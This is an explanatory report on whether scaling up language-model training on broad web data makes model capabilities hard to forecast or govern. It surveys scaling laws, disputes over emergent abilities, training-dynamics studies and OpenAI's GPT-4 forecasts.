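# Does training AI on unconstrained data at very large scale make its results hard to predict or govern?

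## What exactly is being claimed?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting text. In the process, the model gains skills, such as translating or writing code, that developers did not program directly. Most of the text comes from the web, and nobody reads more than a small fraction of it beforehand. Making models bigger and training them on more text has been a dependable way to improve them, but it takes ever more computing power.

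Critics say that training AI on unconstrained data at very large scale makes the results volatile. They argue that nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, so rules written in advance won't fit it. This argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Some large parts of training are also quite predictable, so this report first explains how training works.

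### How a large model is trained

A training run is one complete process of fitting a model's parameters to data. It begins with pretraining, which starts from random parameters. The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training software checks how much probability the model gave the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The hope, as Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026), is that the regularities a model learns this way will help it predict text it has not seen.

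Nothing in this procedure is specific to arithmetic, chemistry or programming. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He writes that AI can look from afar like ordinary software, with a separate technique for each capability, but that most of those techniques only harness the intelligence produced by this simpler and less interpretable process.

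Loss is the average error of those predictions over a long text, and lower is better. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that was certain and correct scores 0, one that gave the right token a one-in-two chance scores 0.69, and one that gave it a one-in-seven chance scores 1.95. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A loss of 1.95 means a perplexity of 7, so the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on the test text and on how it is split into tokens, so they can be compared only when both of those are the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the obvious problems with comparing companies by perplexity.

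Unconstrained data is text gathered broadly, mostly from the web, without a defined purpose and without anyone inspecting most of it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes one such collection in more detail than many developers provide. Web pages supplied a little over half of the text the model was trained on, books 30 percent, news 10 percent, and computer code and Wikipedia the rest. The collection held about 2.2 billion documents, which would take a person seventy years to get through at one document a second without stopping.

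A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question. Post-training turns it into a usable system. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards outputs that score well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, writes that RL trains models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and harmless assistants. He adds that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

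### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the amount of calculation it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For pretraining, this is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

In 2020 Kaplan, then working on the same question, and several co-authors showed that loss falls along a regular curve as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to spend a fixed amount of compute, since a developer can buy either a bigger model or a longer course of reading. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

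L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Both of these terms shrink slowly as N and D grow.

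The calculation below uses the formula with its published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28), first for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and then for ten times as many parameters and tokens.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
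| E, the floor | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Perplexity | 6.9 | 6.1 |

Using a hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about an eighth of a point, which halves the gap between the model's loss and the floor. The table doesn't show what the model trained with more compute can do that the other cannot.

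The smaller model in the table is a real one, Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their method. They had calculated that Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, was four times too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, on about four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. So they were able to use small experiments to predict what would work at large scale.

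The published constants have since been corrected. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading colours off a published chart, and found that the printed formula did not fit them. The mismatch came partly from rounding and partly from a fitting program that had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which give losses of about 1.97 and 1.89 in the example. The correction moved the floor, E, by as much as the whole gain originally predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. The practical advice changed less. The corrected formula still recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the advice to grow model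 and data together robust.

Even loss forecasts become shaky when they extrapolate. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for different sets of constants that fit the same small runs almost equally well. On artificial data, they found two fits, each within 1 percent of the best possible, whose estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed 75-fold at 300 times the scale of the largest run. On four real data sets, estimates from fits at least as good as the standard one differed by factors of 14 to 146. These factors make the fits look further apart than they are, because the loss curve is so flat that a small difference in predicted loss becomes a huge difference in compute. Still, they leave a developer with only a vague estimate of how much it must spend to reach a given loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also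 reports that the Hoffmann formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate beyond the runs it was fitted on.

The formula also assumes a fixed training method, with no term for better algorithms or for when someone will find them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. It is fair to say that loss is predictable for a developer who keeps to one method and does not extrapolate too far, but it is less predictable for outsiders trying to guess next year's models.

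### Predictable on average, surprising in detail

The most careful early statement of the worry came from Anthropic, a company that builds these models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, including Kaplan, argue that large models are highly predictable in one way and highly unpredictable in another. They break this into four claims.

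- General performance improves smoothly. If developers scale up model size, data and compute in the right proportions, loss falls predictably, and performance averaged over many downstream tasks (specific tests of ability, such as arithmetic or coding) tends to rise with it.
- Specific abilities can arrive abruptly. Performance on a single task may stay near zero over a long range of model sizes and then climb steeply, as three-digit addition did in OpenAI's GPT-3.
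- Inputs are open-ended. People can type anything, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to supply the input that brings it out, even long after training.
- Outputs are open-ended too. Even with the model and the question fixed, it is hard to say in advance what will come back, or whether it will be harmful.

The first two claims seem to contradict each other, and the paper uses an analogy with the weather to explain how both can be true. Daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages because single data points vary more than averages do. Similarly, any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance barely changes. Suppose one token in a million of the test text is the answer to a three-digit sum, and a model goes from guessing among a thousand possible answers to always being right. Its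 loss on those tokens drops from 6.9 to 0, but its overall loss drops by only about 0.000007, too little to notice when fitting a scaling law.

The analogy makes prediction look a little easier than it is for AI developers. Meteorologists know which quantities they need to forecast and have long records of all of them, but a developer has no complete list of the things a model might turn out to do. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they count the tasks nobody measures as part of their thesis.

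Their experiment on open-ended inputs uses one of those unmeasured tasks, which they chose because they think language models should never perform it. They asked models of increasing size to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The cases came from more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk-scoring program called COMPAS had already assessed. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, against 66 percent for COMPAS. It also reproduced a racial bias. When the description included race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Without race in the description, the model's ratio was 1.5. The model made such errors less often than COMPAS for both groups, and the researchers warn that data sets of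 this kind contain measurement errors and biases.

Nobody had set out to build a recidivism predictor, but the models could act as a mediocre, biased one, which supports the claim about inputs. This result is weaker evidence for the claim about abruptness, because accuracy rose with model size and the bias grew smoothly once models passed about 12 billion parameters. Toxic language also increased steadily with size in the paper's measurements. Someone could have made a decent guess about the large models by plotting these curves for small ones, but the difficulty was in thinking to do so.

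That weakens one version of the thesis, that large models are erratic, and supports another, that they have more behaviours than anyone has time to check. The paper's video game example fits the second version. The makers of AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject with the right inputs.

### Why predictability speeds things up

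Ganguli and colleagues argue that when a company decides whether to invest in a large model, the predictable effects of scale outweigh the unpredictable ones. Scaling laws "de-risk" the investment, in the paper's term, because the company can use them to estimate what a model will cost and, wherever something valuable improves in step with loss, what it will earn. The company doesn't need to know which search queries a model will improve, because revenue depends on the average over all of them. But a single harmful ability can matter a great deal, and average performance doesn't reveal it.

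Companies therefore fund the next model because some of its improvement is predictable, even though it will be unpredictable in other ways. Scientific interest and prestige also motivate them. The paper supports this with a timeline showing that, about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States followed with a burst of models of similar size. The timeline fits the argument, but it would look much the same if competitors had simply seen GPT-3 work and copied it. A memo for policymakers, Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), keeps the economic explanation, stating that organisations are building these systems despite the risks because much of the uncertainty in developing them has gone.

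### Who presses the claim and who doubts it

Campaigners for a halt to AI development make the strongest version of this claim. PauseAI's *AI models are unpredictable digital brains*, a page written around 2024, says that models gain unexpected abilities as they grow or take in more data, and that it is very hard to predict which ones. Its main example is that, 18 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, researchers found that the model could hack websites on its own. That long delay is evidence about testing more than about forecasting.

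In November 2026, Pachocki published a chart of the loss of OpenAI's successive models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, replied in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) had written in the essay *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of its model Mythos.

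Some laboratory leaders now make similar claims. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the company's then forthcoming model that "no one fully understands the consequences of this." This is a somewhat different claim, since consequences are a broader matter than abilities. Pachocki comes closer. According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese trade press report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据*, he attributes most hard-to-predict abilities to improvements in pretraining and expects further gains to bring abilities that nobody can yet test for. In another essay, *An Alien Mind*, he says that he expects capability jumps in the next few years to be at least as large as the recent ones, and that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if it has to. These leaders know their own models better than any outsider does, but they also sell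 them, and saying a model is too powerful to understand can help sell it. Their testimony is therefore useful evidence, but it cannot settle the matter.

Much of the doubt concerns emergence, the appearance in larger models of an ability that could not be measured in smaller ones. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes the typical pattern, in which performance stays flat as models grow and then rises sharply at a point nobody knows how to predict. The question in its subtitle is whether this is fundamental, a mirage, or both. If the jumps are partly a product of how researchers measure ability, better measurement might make them predictable. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses a stricter definition from complexity science, in which a system of many parts shows a new higher-level property that a simpler, higher-level theory can describe, so an ability does not count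 as emergent just because it surprised developers.

Kaplan co-wrote the 2022 paper on surprise, yet in 2026 he writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two views are compatible because "how strong" refers to an overall level, while Yudkowsky is asking for a list of abilities. Much of the disagreement is between people asking for different forecasts.

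### Four claims to test

Taken apart, the argument contains four claims that evidence could support or refute.

1. Abilities cannot be forecast. Before a run, nobody can say which specific tasks the finished model will manage, or how well. Forecasters who wrote down scores for a varied list of tasks beforehand, and kept getting them right, would refute this.
2. The same recipe gives different models. Every run involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, and a number called the seed fixes them. If two runs that differ only in their seed produce models that behave differently, then even a perfect description of the recipe does not determine the result. Ganguli and colleagues cite such a case from RL on Atari games, but their own evidence on language models compares different sizes, not repeated runs.
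3. Uninspected data adds surprises. The loss curve itself seems not to mind: Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a collection of web text and on a collection of computer code, and the best balance between model size and data came out nearly the same. Behaviour could be another matter, and the way to find out is to compare models that differ in what they read.
4. Tests after training miss things. How much a test finds depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further. Abilities that turn up after release, when earlier tests had found nothing, count in favour of this claim.

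Critics of scaling also need to show that larger scale makes each of these problems worse, because models of every size can behave in surprising ways.

The claims also differ in how serious the problem would be if they were true. If nobody could forecast a model's abilities but testing reliably found them, a developer could train the model, test it and then decide whether to release it. The failed forecast would cost some money but do little other harm. If forecasts were good on average but training runs varied a lot, a forecast would describe the models a training method tends to produce but could be badly wrong about the model actually trained.

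"Hard to govern" needs its own definition because it does not follow from "hard to predict". A training run is hard to govern when someone has to make a rule or decision before anyone knows the facts it depends on. For example, some laws place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold, measured in FLOP. A legislature that adopts such a threshold has to choose the number before it knows what models trained with that much compute will be able to do. A company also commits its money before the run, usually without a full-scale trial, because it is typically feasible to train a model of the largest size only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues note.

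Under this definition, an unpredictable model may still be governable if the decision can wait until someone has measured the relevant property. A regulator may be unable to govern even a predictable model if the company keeps its forecast private and the regulator has to act without it. Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share even their loss curves.

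## Do new abilities appear without warning?

The first well-known example was arithmetic. OpenAI's report on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), covers eight models of the same design, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The researchers showed each model a few solved sums, asked it to solve a new one, and counted the answer as right only if it matched exactly. Ganguli and colleagues point out that every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1 percent on three-digit addition. The model with 13 billion scored 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion scored 80 percent.

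Memorisation doesn't explain the largest model's ability to add. OpenAI searched the training data for the 2,000 addition problems in its test and found only 17 of them. The model also sometimes failed to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculating.

Gopher, from Google's AI lab DeepMind, made a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Small versions of Gopher stayed below 30 percent, and the full model reached 60 percent.

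Both graphs have a large gap, though. OpenAI's family had no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's had none between 7 and 280 billion, so nobody saw how scores changed in the range where they rose. And although the small Gopher models gave little sign that a larger one would score 60 percent, forecasters did expect some model to reach that level. According to DeepMind's report, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), 73 competitive forecasters had predicted on average that the best score in the field would be 57 percent by June 2022 and 63 percent by June 2023. Gopher passed the first mark about six months early. Chinchilla then scored 67.6 percent with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues report, so a high score on the exam doesn't require a fixed model size.

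### A catalogue of jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases and proposed a definition that later researchers have debated. They call an ability emergent if smaller models score near chance and models past some size score well above it. They argue that extending the curve for the smaller models could not have predicted such an ability.

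Their catalogue lists the compute at which each ability first appeared: 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for three-digit addition, 1.3 × 10^23 for solving maths word problems by writing out the intermediate steps, and 2.5 × 10^24 for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Two of the researchers also sorted the tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of 210 from many contributors, by hand. They classed 67 tasks, about a third, as emergent, meaning that performance jumped. They classed 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, meaning that no model yet did better than chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups. There was no clear pattern in which tasks jumped, and relatively few were in mathematics, the source of the earliest examples.

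The size at which an ability appears also varies with the family of models and how they are trained, so each threshold in the catalogue applies only to one family and one way of training it. On 14 of the tasks, a Google model called PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters. The largest versions of GPT-3 and of LaMDA, another Google model, did not, although both were bigger and had used more compute. Better training data may have been the reason. One team found that training a model to follow written instructions made it worse at 8 billion parameters and helped only at 68 billion, but another team soon got the method to work at 11 billion.

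The word "emergence" has caused some confusion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* notes that some researchers use it for any ability that developers did not explicitly train for, whether or not it appeared suddenly. The definition in the catalogue requires a rise to be both sharp and hard to predict, but some sharp rises can be predicted, which gives people a chance to prepare.

### How scoring can produce a jump

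*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford, argues that the jumps in ability come mostly from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, so that the probability of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. But many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If the answer is k tokens long, the model gets each one right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

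P(whole answer right) = p^k

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an answer has ten parts, errors are independent, and only fully correct answers count, the score can jump even when accuracy on each part improves only slightly. Raising that accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of errors from five to two, but the score only reaches 11 percent. An increase from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error per answer on average and adds about 55 points to the score.

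Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and its developers may well conclude that it can't do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues add a third cause: too few large models to compare. The GPT-3 and Gopher graphs have this problem.

They admit that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but the formula still produces curves shaped like the published ones. A rough calculation for GPT-3 treats a three-digit sum as three independent digits. A score of 1 percent then means getting each digit right about 22 percent of the time, a score of 8 percent means 43 percent, and a score of 80 percent means 93 percent. Random guessing would get each digit right 10 percent of the time. Measured per digit, the 13-billion-parameter model had already made considerable progress,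 and the last step looks like a big improvement across a thirteenfold increase in size rather than the sudden appearance of arithmetic.

### What happened when they changed the score

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could then query multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the researchers counted only exact matches as correct, performance on the longer answers jumped, as earlier papers had reported. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, the curve became smooth. By generating more test questions, they also found that every model did better than chance even on exact matches.

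The BIG-Bench analysis had to rely mostly on published results. Of the 39 preferred scoring rules for BIG-Bench tasks, at most five showed any jumps. More than 92 percent of the jumps that Wei had marked by hand appeared under two rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. The 92 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both rules are very common and most of the jumps would appear under them whichever theory was right.

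A more direct check used LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Its scores on some multiple-choice tasks had jumped, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Larger versions of one network reconstructed pictures with steadily less error. But when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

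Some readers concluded more than the paper supports. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) headed part of its summary "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the published cases look like products of the analysis, and they tell readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

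A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had considered whether the scoring method explained the jumps, and called it at best an incomplete explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved across small models even though their scores stayed near chance, which fits the mirage account. But when they rescored three tasks that require written answers, using measures that give partial credit, the jumps remained.

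The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also denies that the jumps disappear, and lists modular arithmetic, a task about the periodic table and two translation tasks as remaining cases. It criticises the formula that Schaeffer's team used to find jumps in BIG-Bench, which divides the total gain by the median change between neighbouring model sizes. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the formula would give 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although most people would see a jump in those scores. Researchers also disagree about which tasks show jumps. Wei's list, for example, classifies the periodic table task as improving smoothly.

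The Brier score has its own problem, as Du, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Lower scores are better. On a question with four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, while a model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less sure of its guesses, without learning anything about the subject. Wei's team had seen something similar on three multiple-choice tasks. The models' loss fell on both the wrong and right options, and the two curves separated only around the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

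Du's team ran a cleaner experiment, training more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenized the same way. The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters. During the three longest runs, the team saved a copy of the model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it. They then plotted scores on 12 tests against loss instead of model size, which earlier studies had used.

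On each test, two models with equal loss scored about the same, even if one was much bigger and the other had been trained on much more text. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in English and Chinese. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

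Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous scores. The probability that models gave to the right option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but got no better than 0.75, the score for spreading probability evenly across the options. This is good evidence that the scoring method doesn't fully explain the sudden improvement, at least for exams. The maths result is less secure because models got credit only for the exact final answer, and the analysis with continuous scores didn't cover it.

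Scores on these curves climb gradually below 2.2 rather than jumping. This makes the change much less dramatic but no easier to forecast, because every model above that threshold scores about 25 percent on MMLU, and extending a flat line predicts only that same score.

A known threshold like this gives some warning, because a developer can forecast loss and estimate when a training run will reach it. But somebody has to train a model past the threshold to find it. The figure of 2.2 also holds only for this text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Du and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether there are more such thresholds at lower losses.

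### Watching abilities arrive during training

Most of this evidence comes from finished models, often in only a handful of sizes. More recently, several teams have followed small models through pretraining, using saved copies to measure performance at many more points. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that a jump these teams see under all-or-nothing scoring will become gradual under a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If the continuous measure also jumps, that would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

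Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report jumps of this kind in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training. They tested five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size. In one test, the model reads the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to produce another 9. The probability of the right token stays very small for a long time, then rises sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, these copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous score, so a pass/fail threshold can't have created the jump. Log-probability would be a stricter test, since it would also show progress from one in a million to one in a thousand.

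More convincingly, they found a cause inside the model. When a language model predicts the next token, many separate units called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens. Just before the jump, two important heads spread their weight roughly evenly. Just after it, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied. When the researchers pasted the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier copy of the model, it recovered most of the missing performance. The jump therefore came from a specific change in the model over a short stretch of training rather than from the scoring.

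Larger models made the change earlier and more reliably. All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned to repeat the numbers, while some runs of smaller models never did, depending on their random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also finds that results from different seeds form clusters when measured with a continuous score. A researcher who looked at only one finished model of each size could easily find the ability missing at small sizes and present at large ones, which is the pattern in Wei's catalogue.

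Baherwani and colleagues also trained a toy model on strings of 16 bits, where each output bit depended on three of the input bits. Its total loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply as it learned the rule for another output bit. If a language model learns an enormous number of things at different times, separate drops like these could add up to the smooth curve of a scaling law. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis much like this and say it merits more study.

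Grammar seems to follow a milder version of the pattern. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), training loss fell smoothly while different grammatical abilities improved at different points in the run, so nobody could have predicted from the loss curve when a given ability would start to improve. For most kinds of grammar, the gap in log-probability between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one widened over the same period in which accuracy rose.

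Some abilities come and go during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on a set of specially designed tests swung back and forth, even when the researchers measured it with probabilities. Scores on ten common data sets meanwhile stayed stable, so a developer who tracked only those would have missed the swings.

Different models learn skills in a somewhat similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares this order across 36 pairs of models. When a skill counted as learned once the model passed a fixed score, the average correlation was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. When it counted as learned once the model reached half of its own best score, the correlation dropped to 0.53. One model can therefore give a rough idea of what the next will learn first, but how rough depends a lot on how "learned" is defined.

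The models in these experiments are much smaller than the ones that worry people. The largest Pythia model in the attention study is more than 400 times smaller than GPT-3, and the tests are about as simple as repeating a number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still treats the question of whether abilities emerge suddenly as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence should hold up under a different metric, a different slice of the test and a different prompt, and that researchers should be able to find a mechanism. The number-repeating result does well on metric and mechanism, but GPT-3's arithmetic, the most famous case, has trouble holding up under a different metric.

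### Would anyone have been warned?

The mirage argument is useful in practice when developers already have a task in mind. To see early signs of an ability, they should score partial progress and use a large test, because small models may be improving long before they get a whole answer right.

But Schaeffer's smooth curves for GPT-3 came three years after OpenAI had trained the models, and fitting a curve to known results is much easier than predicting new ones. Wei and colleagues saw loss improve before scores did, but they still couldn't use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. A proper test would be to fit a curve using only models below that size, record the size at which scores should jump, and then train the larger model.

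Experts have misjudged whether greater scale would produce an ability, even when they had already tested a model on the task. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later did better than chance without any such change.

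Continuous scores also don't help predict abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the published examples are fairly harmless, but dangerous abilities could appear in the same way.

For dangerous abilities, all-or-nothing scoring may be the right kind, because an attack on a computer system that goes wrong at the last step has still failed. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people care about. Their formula shows how steeply the success rate can rise for long tasks. If an attack takes 50 steps and every one has to work, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time.

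Developers can foresee a new ability that takes many steps if they have measured the steps separately, but their forecasts for each step need to be very accurate. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will get each step right 95 percent of the time, give or take 3 points. Even with a forecast that good, the success rate on a task that needs ten correct steps could be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent.

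## How well can a model's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

Developers usually forecast a test score in two steps. First they use a scaling law to predict the planned model's loss from its compute. Then they take smaller models they have already trained, plot each one's test score against its loss, fit a curve to the points and read off the score at the predicted loss. The curve is often S-shaped, because scores start at the level of guessing, rise, and flatten out near a maximum:

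score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

L is the loss, b is the score a model gets by guessing, and a is the most it can gain on top of that. L0 is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. With made-up constants for a four-option exam (b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L0 = 1.95, k = 10), the formula gives:

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.20 | 31% |
| 1.99 | 55% |
| 1.94 | 64% |
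| 1.89 | 73% |
| 1.81 | 85% |

If a developer predicts a loss of 1.94 and is off by 0.05 (less than 3 percent), the model could score anywhere from 55 to 73 percent. The same error matters much less where the curve is flat.

The second step relies on the pattern that Du and colleagues found, in which models with equal loss score about the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that this pattern also holds across different designs and tokenizers, as long as the training data stay the same. In their own experiments on the first step, they could not fit a reliable scaling law to small models with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, they warn, small errors compound when a developer extrapolates the loss.

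### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known successful forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very close.

OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. The pass rate is the share of attempts that work, and the forecast used this formula, where C is compute and α and k are fitted constants:

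−average of log(pass rate) = α / C^k

The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the forecast before training finished, using only information it had before training started. That makes it a real forecast, unlike Schaeffer's later curves for GPT-3.

But OpenAI left the test's 15 hardest problems out of the forecast and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its published graph shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. The other five forecasts were almost as good, according to the report, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

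The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero, and a very low rate takes a huge number of attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore excluded the hardest problems and used only those that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It predicted how much better GPT-4 would get at tasks small models could already occasionally do, but did not predict when a model would first be able to do a task.

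OpenAI wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict, and that it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large training runs. It kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders could not have made the same forecast.

### How often scores follow a smooth curve

Coding problems that small models can sometimes solve might be unusually easy to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined another team's results on 46 tasks to see how common smooth improvement is. On 18 of them (39 percent), scores improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula based on loss.

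Scores on the other 28 tasks were irregular in five ways. On some tasks, they fell as loss improved (inverse scaling). On others, they changed direction (nonmonotonic), improved with a lot of scatter (noisy), or showed no clear direction (trendless). On the rest, they stayed flat and then rose suddenly (breakthrough). These were well-known tests, so obscure tasks don't explain the irregular results.

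The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Developers need a common text to compare models trained on different data, but no text is obviously the right one. Lourie and his co-authors compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another large public collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

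On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, the two collections looked equally good when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked much better when loss was measured on code. A developer using these curves to choose training data could therefore choose differently depending on which text it used to measure loss.

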